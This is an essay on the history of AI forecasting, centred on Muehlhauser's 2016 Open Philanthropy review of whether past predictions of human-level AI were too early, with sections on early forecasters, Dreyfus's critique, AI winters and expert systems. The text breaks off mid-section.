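# Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of past AI forecasts

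## The question Open Philanthropy asked in 2016

Researchers have been publishing dates for the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence since the 1950s. The earliest of those dates passed decades ago without any such machine, and many people have drawn a lesson from this about the forecasts of their own day. Their reasoning, the argument from past hype, has three premises:

1. Past forecasts of human-level AI named dates that were too early.
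2. This happened repeatedly, not just once.
3. Today's forecasters resemble the earlier ones in whatever made the earlier ones wrong.

If all three hold, today's forecasts are probably too early as well. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, set out to check whether they do. He had often come across the view that AI was "prone to repeated over-hype" and wanted to know whether it should change anyone's estimates.

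Muehlhauser was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He joined in 2015, according to his staff biography, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, and now leads the foundation's grant-making on AI governance and international policy. Before that he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, so he knew the small field of AI forecasting well but was not a neutral outsider.

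The foundation asked because the priority it gave to AI risk depended on how soon world-changing AI might arrive. In May 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would place a larger "bet" on this cause that year than on any of its other focus areas, mostly in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He wrote that if he saw a negligible chance of world-changing AI within 20 years, he would still fund the area but would not rank it so high. He also thought it quite plausible that such AI was more than a century away. If the argument from past hype is sound, such AI is likely to arrive later than it would otherwise seem, which weakens the case for the bet.

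### Do today's forecasts look like the failed ones?

The third premise had already appeared in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analysed 95 published predictions of when AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala reported that they could not tell expert predictions apart from non-expert ones or from past predictions that had failed. The most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

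The comparison with failed predictions has a flaw, which the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts explains in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person says AI is ten years away, one says twenty and one says thirty. If there is still no AI by the end of 2010, all three forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. These failures are three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast, while the full set has three of each. The failed forecasts are shorter on average because short forecasts come due first, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. So if the failed forecasts and the full set have the same distribution of lengths, as Armstrong and Sotala found, recent forecasts must differ from old ones, and the similarity they reported is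 evidence against their conclusion.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts was also flawed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her.

None of this disproves the premise. AI Impacts also compared forecasts from before and after 2000 and found them similar, which is some evidence against the recent ones if the older methods were bad. Muehlhauser raised a related worry in an earlier study of AI timelines (estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive). He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will come may say 10 to 50 years by default, because anything sooner seems to need a clear path and anything later seems overconfident. The median forecast appeared, by eye, to have moved about one year later with each calendar year.

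### What the forecasts are about

"Human-level AI" is too loose a phrase for checking anyone's forecast. In that earlier study, Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, took over a term from a survey of AI scientists by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom: high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, meaning AI that can do most human jobs no worse than a typical person does them. He then offered a more exact version. An HLMI is a machine that can

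- do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list,
- at least as well as the median worker paid to do each job,
- after no more than 6 months of training,
- at no more than 10,000 times what that worker costs.

The last condition is so permissive that a machine doing a job that pays $50,000 a year could cost $500 million a year and still qualify. The definition covers what machines can do, whether or not anyone would buy them. Muehlhauser acknowledged this, and noted that someone interested in the job market might prefer a definition with 70% of occupations, 12 months of training and the same cost as a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI might instead pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ask when a machine will match a 90th-percentile worker at any price. He also expected that by the time a machine reached human level at the last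 required occupation, it would be far beyond human level at many of the others.

Published forecasts rarely specify any of this. Two people who both predict "2040" may have very different machines in mind, and the same is true of the forecasters of the 1960s. Muehlhauser's review therefore keeps using the phrase "HLMI (or something like it)".

Open Philanthropy's own decisions turned on a different milestone. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which an AI could pass in any of three ways:

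- by doing all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
- by doing the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, in 2016, at roughly human cost;
- by being a technology, such as AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a transition.

Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be mostly the looser concept. He thought an HLMI would probably count as transformative, while an AI that greatly sped up science and could do little else might be transformative without being an HLMI. However, an HLMI that needed the full 10,000-fold cost allowance would fail the test about jobs. The difference between the two milestones matters for the argument from past hype because the old forecasts were about machines with the full range of human abilities, while the foundation was betting on AI that could lack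 most of them.

### Too early, too sure, or neither

Over-optimism and overconfidence are different faults, though critics of old AI forecasts often treat them as one. Over-optimism means expecting something sooner than it comes. Overconfidence means giving probabilities that are too extreme, or date ranges that are too narrow, given what the forecaster knows. A forecaster can be overconfident that something will come late as well as that it will come soon. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

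A hypothetical example shows how they differ. In 2000, four forecasters consider the same 100 possible inventions, and each gives every invention the same probability of existing by 2020. In 2020, 30 of the inventions exist.

| Probability given to each | Arrivals expected | Actual arrivals | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90 | 30 | Over-optimistic and overconfident |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | Over-optimistic, not overconfident |
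| 30% | 30 | 30 | Calibrated |
| 5% | 5 | 30 | Too pessimistic, and overconfident |

The forecaster in the last row was 95% sure that each invention would fail to appear, but was right only 70% of the time. This forecaster was too sceptical, so correcting for "hype" would make the error worse. The calibrated forecaster is not much use either, having no idea which 30 inventions would arrive. That forecaster lacks what Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, calls resolution, the skill of giving high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what does not.

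Suppose a fifth forecaster picks 20 of the inventions and says they will exist by 2020, without giving probabilities, and ten of them do. Nobody can score her, because she was badly overconfident if she meant "90% likely" each time but perfectly calibrated if she meant "as likely as not". Muehlhauser made the same point in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), after looking for usable track records of forecasts ten or more years ahead and mostly failing to find any. Forecasters seldom gave numbers, and it was often unclear what they were predicting. For example, one forecaster in 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but that description doesn't settle whether a program that beats people at chess would count.

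Scoring forecasts is routine once they have numerical probabilities. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, checked 743 of Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants and found them reasonably well calibrated overall. The exception was the forecasts that staff had made with more than 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, though there were just eight of them.

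Some early AI researchers named a date for HLMI without giving a probability. Now that those dates have passed, we know the predictions were too early, but we still can't tell how confident the researchers were or whether their predictions were unreasonable.

### How Muehlhauser worked, and what he found

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many published predictions so that he could read them in context. He also asked how he would have judged the optimists and their critics if he had been alive at the time and trying to make his own forecast.

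This last exercise bears on the third premise. If a careful outsider in 1965 could have seen that the forecasts were weak, then a careful outsider in 2016 has some hope of telling good forecasts from bad ones, and need not discount them all equally. The exercise is also the least reliable part of the method, because nobody can forget what happened next. Muehlhauser conceded that he would never know what it is like to read a 1965 critique of AI without knowing about the fifty years that followed.

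He found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, though later writers have commonly exaggerated some of the best-known predictions from that period. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss HLMI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier failure had made them cautious. The second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. He also found that the collection of individual forecasts people used to study the question was not very diverse. He could not tell whether critics at the time would have persuaded him, but he guessed that the most substantive of them, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, would have.

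This account weakens the second premise most. If it is right, the field had only one period of serious over-optimism about human-level AI, and the other famous boom was about something else.

Muehlhauser called the investigation "necessarily incomplete and non-systematic". He had not collected figures on how funding rose and fell, compared successive editions of AI textbooks, or asked the surviving pioneers what they remembered expecting. He had found several forecasts that were missing from the existing collection and suspected there were many more. He had also concentrated on the earliest years of the field and suggested that someone study the 1970s through the 2000s more thoroughly. This last gap matters most, because the evidence against "repeatedly" has to come from the decades after 1973, which he studied least. He presented his conclusions as impressions and said he would like to know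 whether other people reading similar sources would form the same ones.

### What Karnofsky took from it

The foundation used the findings right away. Karnofsky cited a version of Muehlhauser's review in his May 2016 post on transformative AI, though the review was last updated that September. People had told him to heavily discount the views of current researchers because of past "false alarms". After reading the review, he accepted that researchers had overestimated the pace of progress in at least one period, and that there was a substantial chance the foundation would have believed them. He saw little sign of similar overestimation afterwards, writing that researchers had been fairly circumspect since the 1970s and that even the early forecasts "may well have been rational, if ultimately inaccurate".

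He still thought some discount was right, because people tend to be over-enthusiastic about their own field, but he claimed that the history gave little additional reason for one. One bad period out of one or two supports this modest conclusion reasonably well. It does not imply that the forecasts of 2016 were good.

In the same post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He called that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. These numbers did not come from the review of past forecasts or, for the most part, from surveys. In the survey he considered most useful, which polled the most-cited living AI scientists, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024 (the mean answer was 2034), but Karnofsky suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought. He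 also found little use in estimates of when computers would match the processing power of a human brain.

Karnofsky put much more weight on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah (who both later co-founded the AI company Anthropic) and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other early-career researchers, they had been drawing up a list of the core unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's views pointed to a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky acknowledged the weakness of this evidence, since the three advisers were close friends of his, all relatively junior, and not a representative sample of the field.

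His figure is also the same as theirs. Both are lower bounds, so they don't show whether he lowered his estimate to allow for enthusiasm, or by how much.

The review's role was to answer an objection. Karnofsky listed the results that could have led him to a probability below 10%: a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems, more pessimistic advisers, later survey dates and slower hardware trends. He did not include the record of past forecasts. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the copy of the post on Coefficient Giving's site, he wrote that the surveys and trends would not justify his view by themselves. He saw no way for outside readers to reach his view of the unsolved problems except by becoming technical experts or finding advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his.

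## Forecasts of human-level AI from 1956 to 1973, and their critics

The evidence that early researchers were over-optimistic about HLMI comes from the forecasts of a handful of people. AI became a field at a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of the field's early publications don't forecast how quickly AI would reach human level. The best-known exceptions are by Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two of the field's founders, and by the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good.

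### Simon and Minsky

In November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the talk, which Simon had written with his colleague Allen Newell. He told the audience that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he did give one for four narrower predictions, which Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, later quoted in order to check them. Within ten years:

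- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

The chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of 10. IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997, according to the online catalogue AGIRecord. The theorem prediction is harder to date because people disagree about which theorems are important, but AI systems had proved several famous conjectures by late 2026, so it came true at most 59 years late. The other two predictions are too vague to score.

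None of the four is a forecast of HLMI. Simon (1998) wrote in an email that they "had nothing to do with the Turing Test", the proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. However, some of the first AI researchers believed that a program that played great chess would capture the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue showed that they were wrong, since it could do little except play chess. HLMI would therefore not necessarily have followed even if Simon had been right about the date for chess.

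Minsky's forecasts were more direct. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he expected this by 1992 to 1997. The 1967 forecast is the clearest case of a leading researcher predicting something like HLMI far too early.

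John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, may have been even more optimistic. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy's goal was a fully intelligent machine within a decade, but Moravec wrote this in 1988, and Muehlhauser found no forecast by McCarthy from the time.

### Good's receding date

Good is the most useful of the optimists because he gave ranges and returned to the question several times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central date.

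Good's guess applied only if someone built such a brain within the next 100 years, which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he meant 60%, for example, he saw a 40% chance that no such brain would exist by 2059, and at most a 60% chance that one would exist by 1989. Quoting him as saying "20 years" makes him sound much surer than he was.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
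| --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989, if by 2059 |
| 1962 | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004, centred on 1994 |

The 1962 forecast also included a cost estimate of $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which contained the 1965 forecast, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers* (1970), Good still expected the machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers.

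Good's wording changed over the years, but his forecasts are roughly comparable. He argued in 1959 that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to being able to improve on itself, so he expected the first useful brain and the intelligence explosion to arrive at nearly the same time. Between 1962 and 1970 he postponed his central date by 16 years, twice the time that had passed.

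His account of how the machine would work was far more accurate than his dates. In 1965 he expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly from reward and punishment and be good with language, which fairly describes today's leading AI systems.

### Two famous quotations

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people have read too much into this line and doubts that Simon was describing HLMI, because in the same passage Simon predicted that people would keep their jobs wherever they had a comparative advantage. Simon expected them to have one in rough physical surroundings, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine.

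But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or serve 10 customers, while a person can process 5 invoices or serve 5 customers. In the time it takes to serve one customer, the machine could process ten invoices, but the person could process only one. As long as machine time is scarce, the person should serve the customers.

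Simon predicted that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work, but that people would "economically" still do some of it. The first claim is about capability, as is Muehlhauser's own definition of HLMI, so it looks more like a failed forecast of HLMI than Muehlhauser allows. Some doubt remains because Simon did not specify how well the machines would do the work. Counting the forecast as a failure makes the years before 1973 look worse, but it doesn't add a second period of over-optimism.

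Muehlhauser's case against the other quotation is much stronger. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "from three to eight years", so by 1978. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this was a little wishful and commonly suggested 15 years.

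Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called it "made up". The article has plain errors that support him:

- Darrach misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky" throughout.
- He called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".
- He wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.
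- He described watching it hurry from office to office. Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said that the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for him.

The reporter's carelessness makes the report poor evidence for either "three to eight years" or "15 years". Minsky's own account of what he believed is also doubtful. He later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for McCarthy saying anything similar is from 1977, and the earliest for Minsky endorsing it is from 1981. The range also fits badly with what Minsky published in 1967, when he was convinced that a generation would be enough. He probably never said "three to eight years", but he was still optimistic.

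### What other researchers expected

The only survey from the period suggests that most researchers were more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near the field, when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level.

| Answer | Dates implied | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 20 years | By 1992 | 27% |
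| In 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Only about a quarter of the respondents were as optimistic as Minsky had been in 1967. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median date was in the 2010s, about 40 years after the survey. The largest group chose the longest option, the only answer that had not been proved wrong by the end of 2022.

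Michie does not seem to have asked how confident the respondents were, so the survey cannot show whether they were overconfident. By the time of the survey in 1972, researchers had also seen several disappointments, and a survey in 1962 might have had quite different results. Other specialists were guarded too by the early 1970s. *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from human-level intelligence.

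Some earlier forecasts were more moderate. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported a US Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work closely together in the meantime, perhaps for 15 years, though he wrote that it might be "10 or 500".

### Dreyfus's case against the methods

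The most detailed criticism came in a report Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research centre that was itself working on AI. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate an AI programme headed by Newell and Simon. The report compared the field to alchemy, whose early success in extracting mercury from what looked like dirt had encouraged centuries of failed attempts to make gold.

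Dreyfus began by reviewing the field's results, and found early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. A program at Los Alamos had played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board in 1956. He wrote that the only improvement nine years later was that programs played poorly on a full board. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and had mainly learned how complicated language was.

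He also showed that short-range forecasts were already failing. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems, claimed that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Three years later, no machine was doing so. In 1957 another researcher promised that within about two years a machine would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimates put a reliable print reader five years away, and in 1963 a leading specialist still saw none coming.

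To explain the pattern, Dreyfus argued that people rely on three abilities that the programs lacked.

**Fringe consciousness** means being influenced by things without attending to them. For example, a chess player notices that a rook is undefended before calculating any moves. Dreyfus called this "zeroing in" and thought it could not be a fast, unconscious version of "counting out" the possibilities. If it were, he asked, why would the player then switch to slow conscious calculation instead of letting the unconscious process finish?

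**Separating the essential from the inessential** makes a problem manageable. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver worked by reducing the difference between a starting point and a goal, and a related program planned its route by ignoring unimportant steps. But the programmers had sorted the twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran, so in Dreyfus's view they had done the part that required insight themselves.

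**Ambiguity tolerance** is the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation, in which a child finds his toy box and "the box was in the pen". Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a machine all such knowledge, since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

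Dreyfus then attacked the assumption behind the optimism, that all thinking consists of discrete steps like those of a computer program. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain's physics and chemistry. But this doesn't show that the brain itself works in discrete steps. A chemical solution, for example, settles into equilibrium without solving equations. Such a simulation was also impractical, because nobody knew the equations for the brain or could have solved them in a reasonable time.

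Dreyfus therefore thought success on one kind of task was weak evidence about another. He wrote that treating all kinds of task as points on one scale was like saying that a man who had climbed a tree had made progress towards the moon. He expected progress with rote association and with simple formal tasks, such as draughts, where a program can search far enough ahead. He expected much less with chess and difficult mathematics, and none with ordinary language and everyday judgement.

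Muehlhauser judged these criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", but several of Dreyfus's wider claims now look wrong. He wrote that "the boundary is near", and that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. He also thought that anything beyond simple formal tasks would need a different kind of computer, but neural networks run on digital computers. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, noted that these networks already outperformed people in three of the four stagnant fields, all but problem solving. AI has since made great progress in problem solving too.

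Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by arguing that by "digital computer" Dreyfus usually meant one programmed with the methods of the time, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. This reading fits much of the argument, but not the report's summary, where Dreyfus wrote that progress must await "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the brain. Dreyfus correctly predicted that the methods would stall, but he was wrong about what would replace them.

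Newell and Simon attacked the report vigorously. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Its chapter "Liars?" was about Dreyfus's suggestion that Simon had kept quiet about his chess program's difficulties. Muehlhauser thought AI researchers had otherwise hardly responded, and that when they did, they often misrepresented what Dreyfus had written.

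### Shannon, Pierce and Taube

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been at Dartmouth and was sympathetic to AI. At a panel discussion in 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single component had an easily described job. In 1963 he wrote that if machines ever became smarter than people and took over, it would be "a long way in the future". But he also warned that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially, which makes many prophecies "far too conservative".

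John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, spoke on the same panel and admitted that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on the machines of the day. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted" and replied point by point. Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. "How long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" His objection was sound, because Minsky could never lose a bet that had no deadline.

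Some critics made weaker arguments. In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, ruled out machine intelligence, but he never explained why human brains would escape the same limit.

### Would a careful outsider have known?

Muehlhauser guessed that if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject at the time, mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously tried to make a forecast, he thought his view would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. But he thought he might still have gone wrong, because he might never have read a philosopher's critique of famous computer scientists, or might have assumed it contained a technical mistake he couldn't see.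 The main studies showing how poorly experts forecast also hadn't been published yet.

The obvious objection, which Muehlhauser acknowledged, is hindsight, and it applies to memories too. In Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, someone recalls laughing at the chess prediction because "I knew too much about chess", but places Simon's talk in 1956, a year too early.

Selection also affects which forecasts and critics are remembered. People still read Dreyfus partly because he turned out to be partly right. If AI had succeeded by 1980, his report might now be as obscure as Taube's book. People also repeat experts' famous mistakes but have no reason to repeat their cautious statements. *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Dreyfus as a case study and concludes that experts are generally overconfident, but a collection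 of famous predictions will tend to contain the most striking errors and the luckiest critics. The critics Muehlhauser cites are not a random sample either. He cites Dreyfus's report as pointing to Shannon's sceptical remarks, and Pierce spoke on the same panel as Shannon.

One reply is that Michie's survey did not select forecasts for their fame, yet 59% of respondents gave answers that proved too early. Over-optimism was therefore not limited to a few memorable quotations, though it was much milder in the survey than in the quotations.

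A better reply is that much of Dreyfus's evidence was already available in 1965. By then Gelernter's deadline had passed, the print reader was years overdue and the chess programs were still poor. Anyone with 40 hours could have checked these facts at the time. They were good reasons to distrust Simon's ten-year predictions and to doubt that the methods of the day would lead to HLMI. These facts didn't show when HLMI would arrive, and Dreyfus, Shannon and Pierce gave no date for it.

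## AI winters, expert systems and the forecasts collected after 1973

The argument from past hype depends on the over-optimism of the 1960s having recurred. The popular history of AI seems to show that it did. People usually describe that history as a series of booms, each ending in an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest after disappointing results. The winters are usually dated from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993.

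### Was there a first AI winter?

In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for a British research council, and the British government later ended its support for AI at all but two universities. Around the same time DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, cut its spending on AI.

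Muehlhauser found that some histories date the first AI winter from the events of 1973. But Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 AI's "boomtimes". Nilsson accepted that basic research had run into difficulties, but thought the promise of important applications had sustained overall funding from government and industry.

The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), arguing that the field grew steadily throughout the 1970s. The AI group of the ACM, the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

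Haigh also doubts that the cuts reflected a general judgment against AI. Lighthill's sponsors wanted to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, run in Edinburgh by Donald Michie, who had surveyed researchers about human-level AI the year before. In the United States, Congress had barred DARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. The resulting slowdown was worst at a few famous laboratories. Their members later wrote the memoirs, so people may remember those laboratories' bad years as the history of the whole field.

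Membership figures measure interest, not money or expectations, and Haigh offered them only as a first step, but they still support Muehlhauser's case. Haigh agrees that the founders badly overestimated their methods, but if he is right, no general collapse followed. He accepts that there was a collapse in the late 1980s, but it followed a boom in expert systems. The number of AI winters is therefore a poor measure of how many HLMI forecasts failed.

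Haigh's figures complicate Muehlhauser's explanation that forecasts of HLMI became rare partly because researchers had learned from the early failure. At least 65% of the group's members in 1978 had joined since 1973, so many of them may not have experienced that failure and would have had to learn caution from older colleagues or from their own disappointments. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, for example, first visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974. He recalled finding "explosive growth" there and wondering whether general-purpose intelligence could be far off. The problems looked harder by the time he joined the laboratory a few years later.

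### The expert-system boom

During the 1970s, many researchers gave up on general problem-solvers and began writing programs for narrow tasks. To build an expert system, "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, wrote rules from their answers and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that led to it and asked the specialists what to change.

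The best-known commercial example was R1, also called XCON, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's requirements into a configuration that the factory could build. One rule might add a controller to any order that had a disk drive but no controller. The first version had 480 rules, according to Haigh's sequel, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM. By 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year.

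Other companies followed. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving about $10 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

None of this required progress towards HLMI, since R1 could do only part of one job. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Most companies struggled to find or keep such specialists, and the market soon collapsed.

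### What people were promising in the 1980s

Muehlhauser thought the evidence was mixed but that the hype was mainly about these narrow tools. A 1982 article in *Fortune* might suggest otherwise, because it opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were close to a breakthrough. Muehlhauser took this opening to be a hook, since the rest of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. The journalist warned against the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that success with a simple system is a first step towards a practical, intelligent machine.

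In 1984 the same journalist called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but expected them to improve on human experts in very few jobs. Two critics in that article, the AI researchers Minsky and Roger Schank, argued that the programs mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

AI researchers were also warning each other. At their 1984 national conference, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing a "deep unease" that expectations were too high. In his worst case, the following would happen within five years:

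- the US military's self-driving vehicles would fail;
- Japan would abandon its flagship computing project;
- every start-up would go under;
- researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund AI.

Some people called this scenario the "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. McDermott thought it unlikely, but Haigh writes that it was happening by the end of the decade.

McDermott's list is good evidence of what people were counting on in 1984, and it doesn't include a human-level machine. However, he attributed the unease to researchers "who have been around more than the last four years or so", which suggests that newer researchers were less worried.

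Muehlhauser also cites as evidence a collection of published forecasts that contains only three individual forecasts of HLMI from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computer power and had little to do with expert systems. But the collection is incomplete, and Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey between 1972 and 2005. If nobody asked researchers in the 1980s when they expected HLMI, the lack of forecasts is only weak evidence that they thought it was far off.

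### Broader ambitions

Some projects of the time did aim at more than narrow tools. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers", including some that people could use in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government invested heavily. Americans responded by forming a research consortium, MCC, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. But AI was only one part of the Japanese and American programmes, which also covered chip design, and a computer that understands ordinary language might still be unable to do most jobs.

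Cyc, a project at MCC, is a stronger counterexample, though one ambitious project doesn't show a consensus among experts. Its leader, Doug Lenat, wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to add new facts by itself and even invent new problem-solving methods. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, or ten years with 200 people. After that, the system would learn everything else from books and newspapers. Lenat was proposing something close to a general learning machine on a medium-term schedule, and according to Communications of the ACM, it didn't work out.

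How much the 1980s should count against today's forecasters depends on why the earlier forecasts failed. If AI researchers oversell their work because they need funding, the expert-system boom is a second example of the same fault. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in the 1982 *Fortune* article that scarce funding had once locked researchers into "ever-increasing exaggeration". But if the early forecasts failed because researchers mistook success on narrow tasks for progress towards general intelligence, as Dreyfus argued, most people selling expert systems didn't repeat the mistake, because they weren't claiming to be close to human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The history is evidence that people repeatedly over-hyped AI, but not that experts repeatedly expected HLMI too soon.

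### Who made the 65 forecasts

A large and varied set of dated forecasts would be a more direct test. The best available set began when Muehlhauser's former employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that weren't about general AI, and added some that were missing, which left 65.

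Muehlhauser sorted these into four groups:

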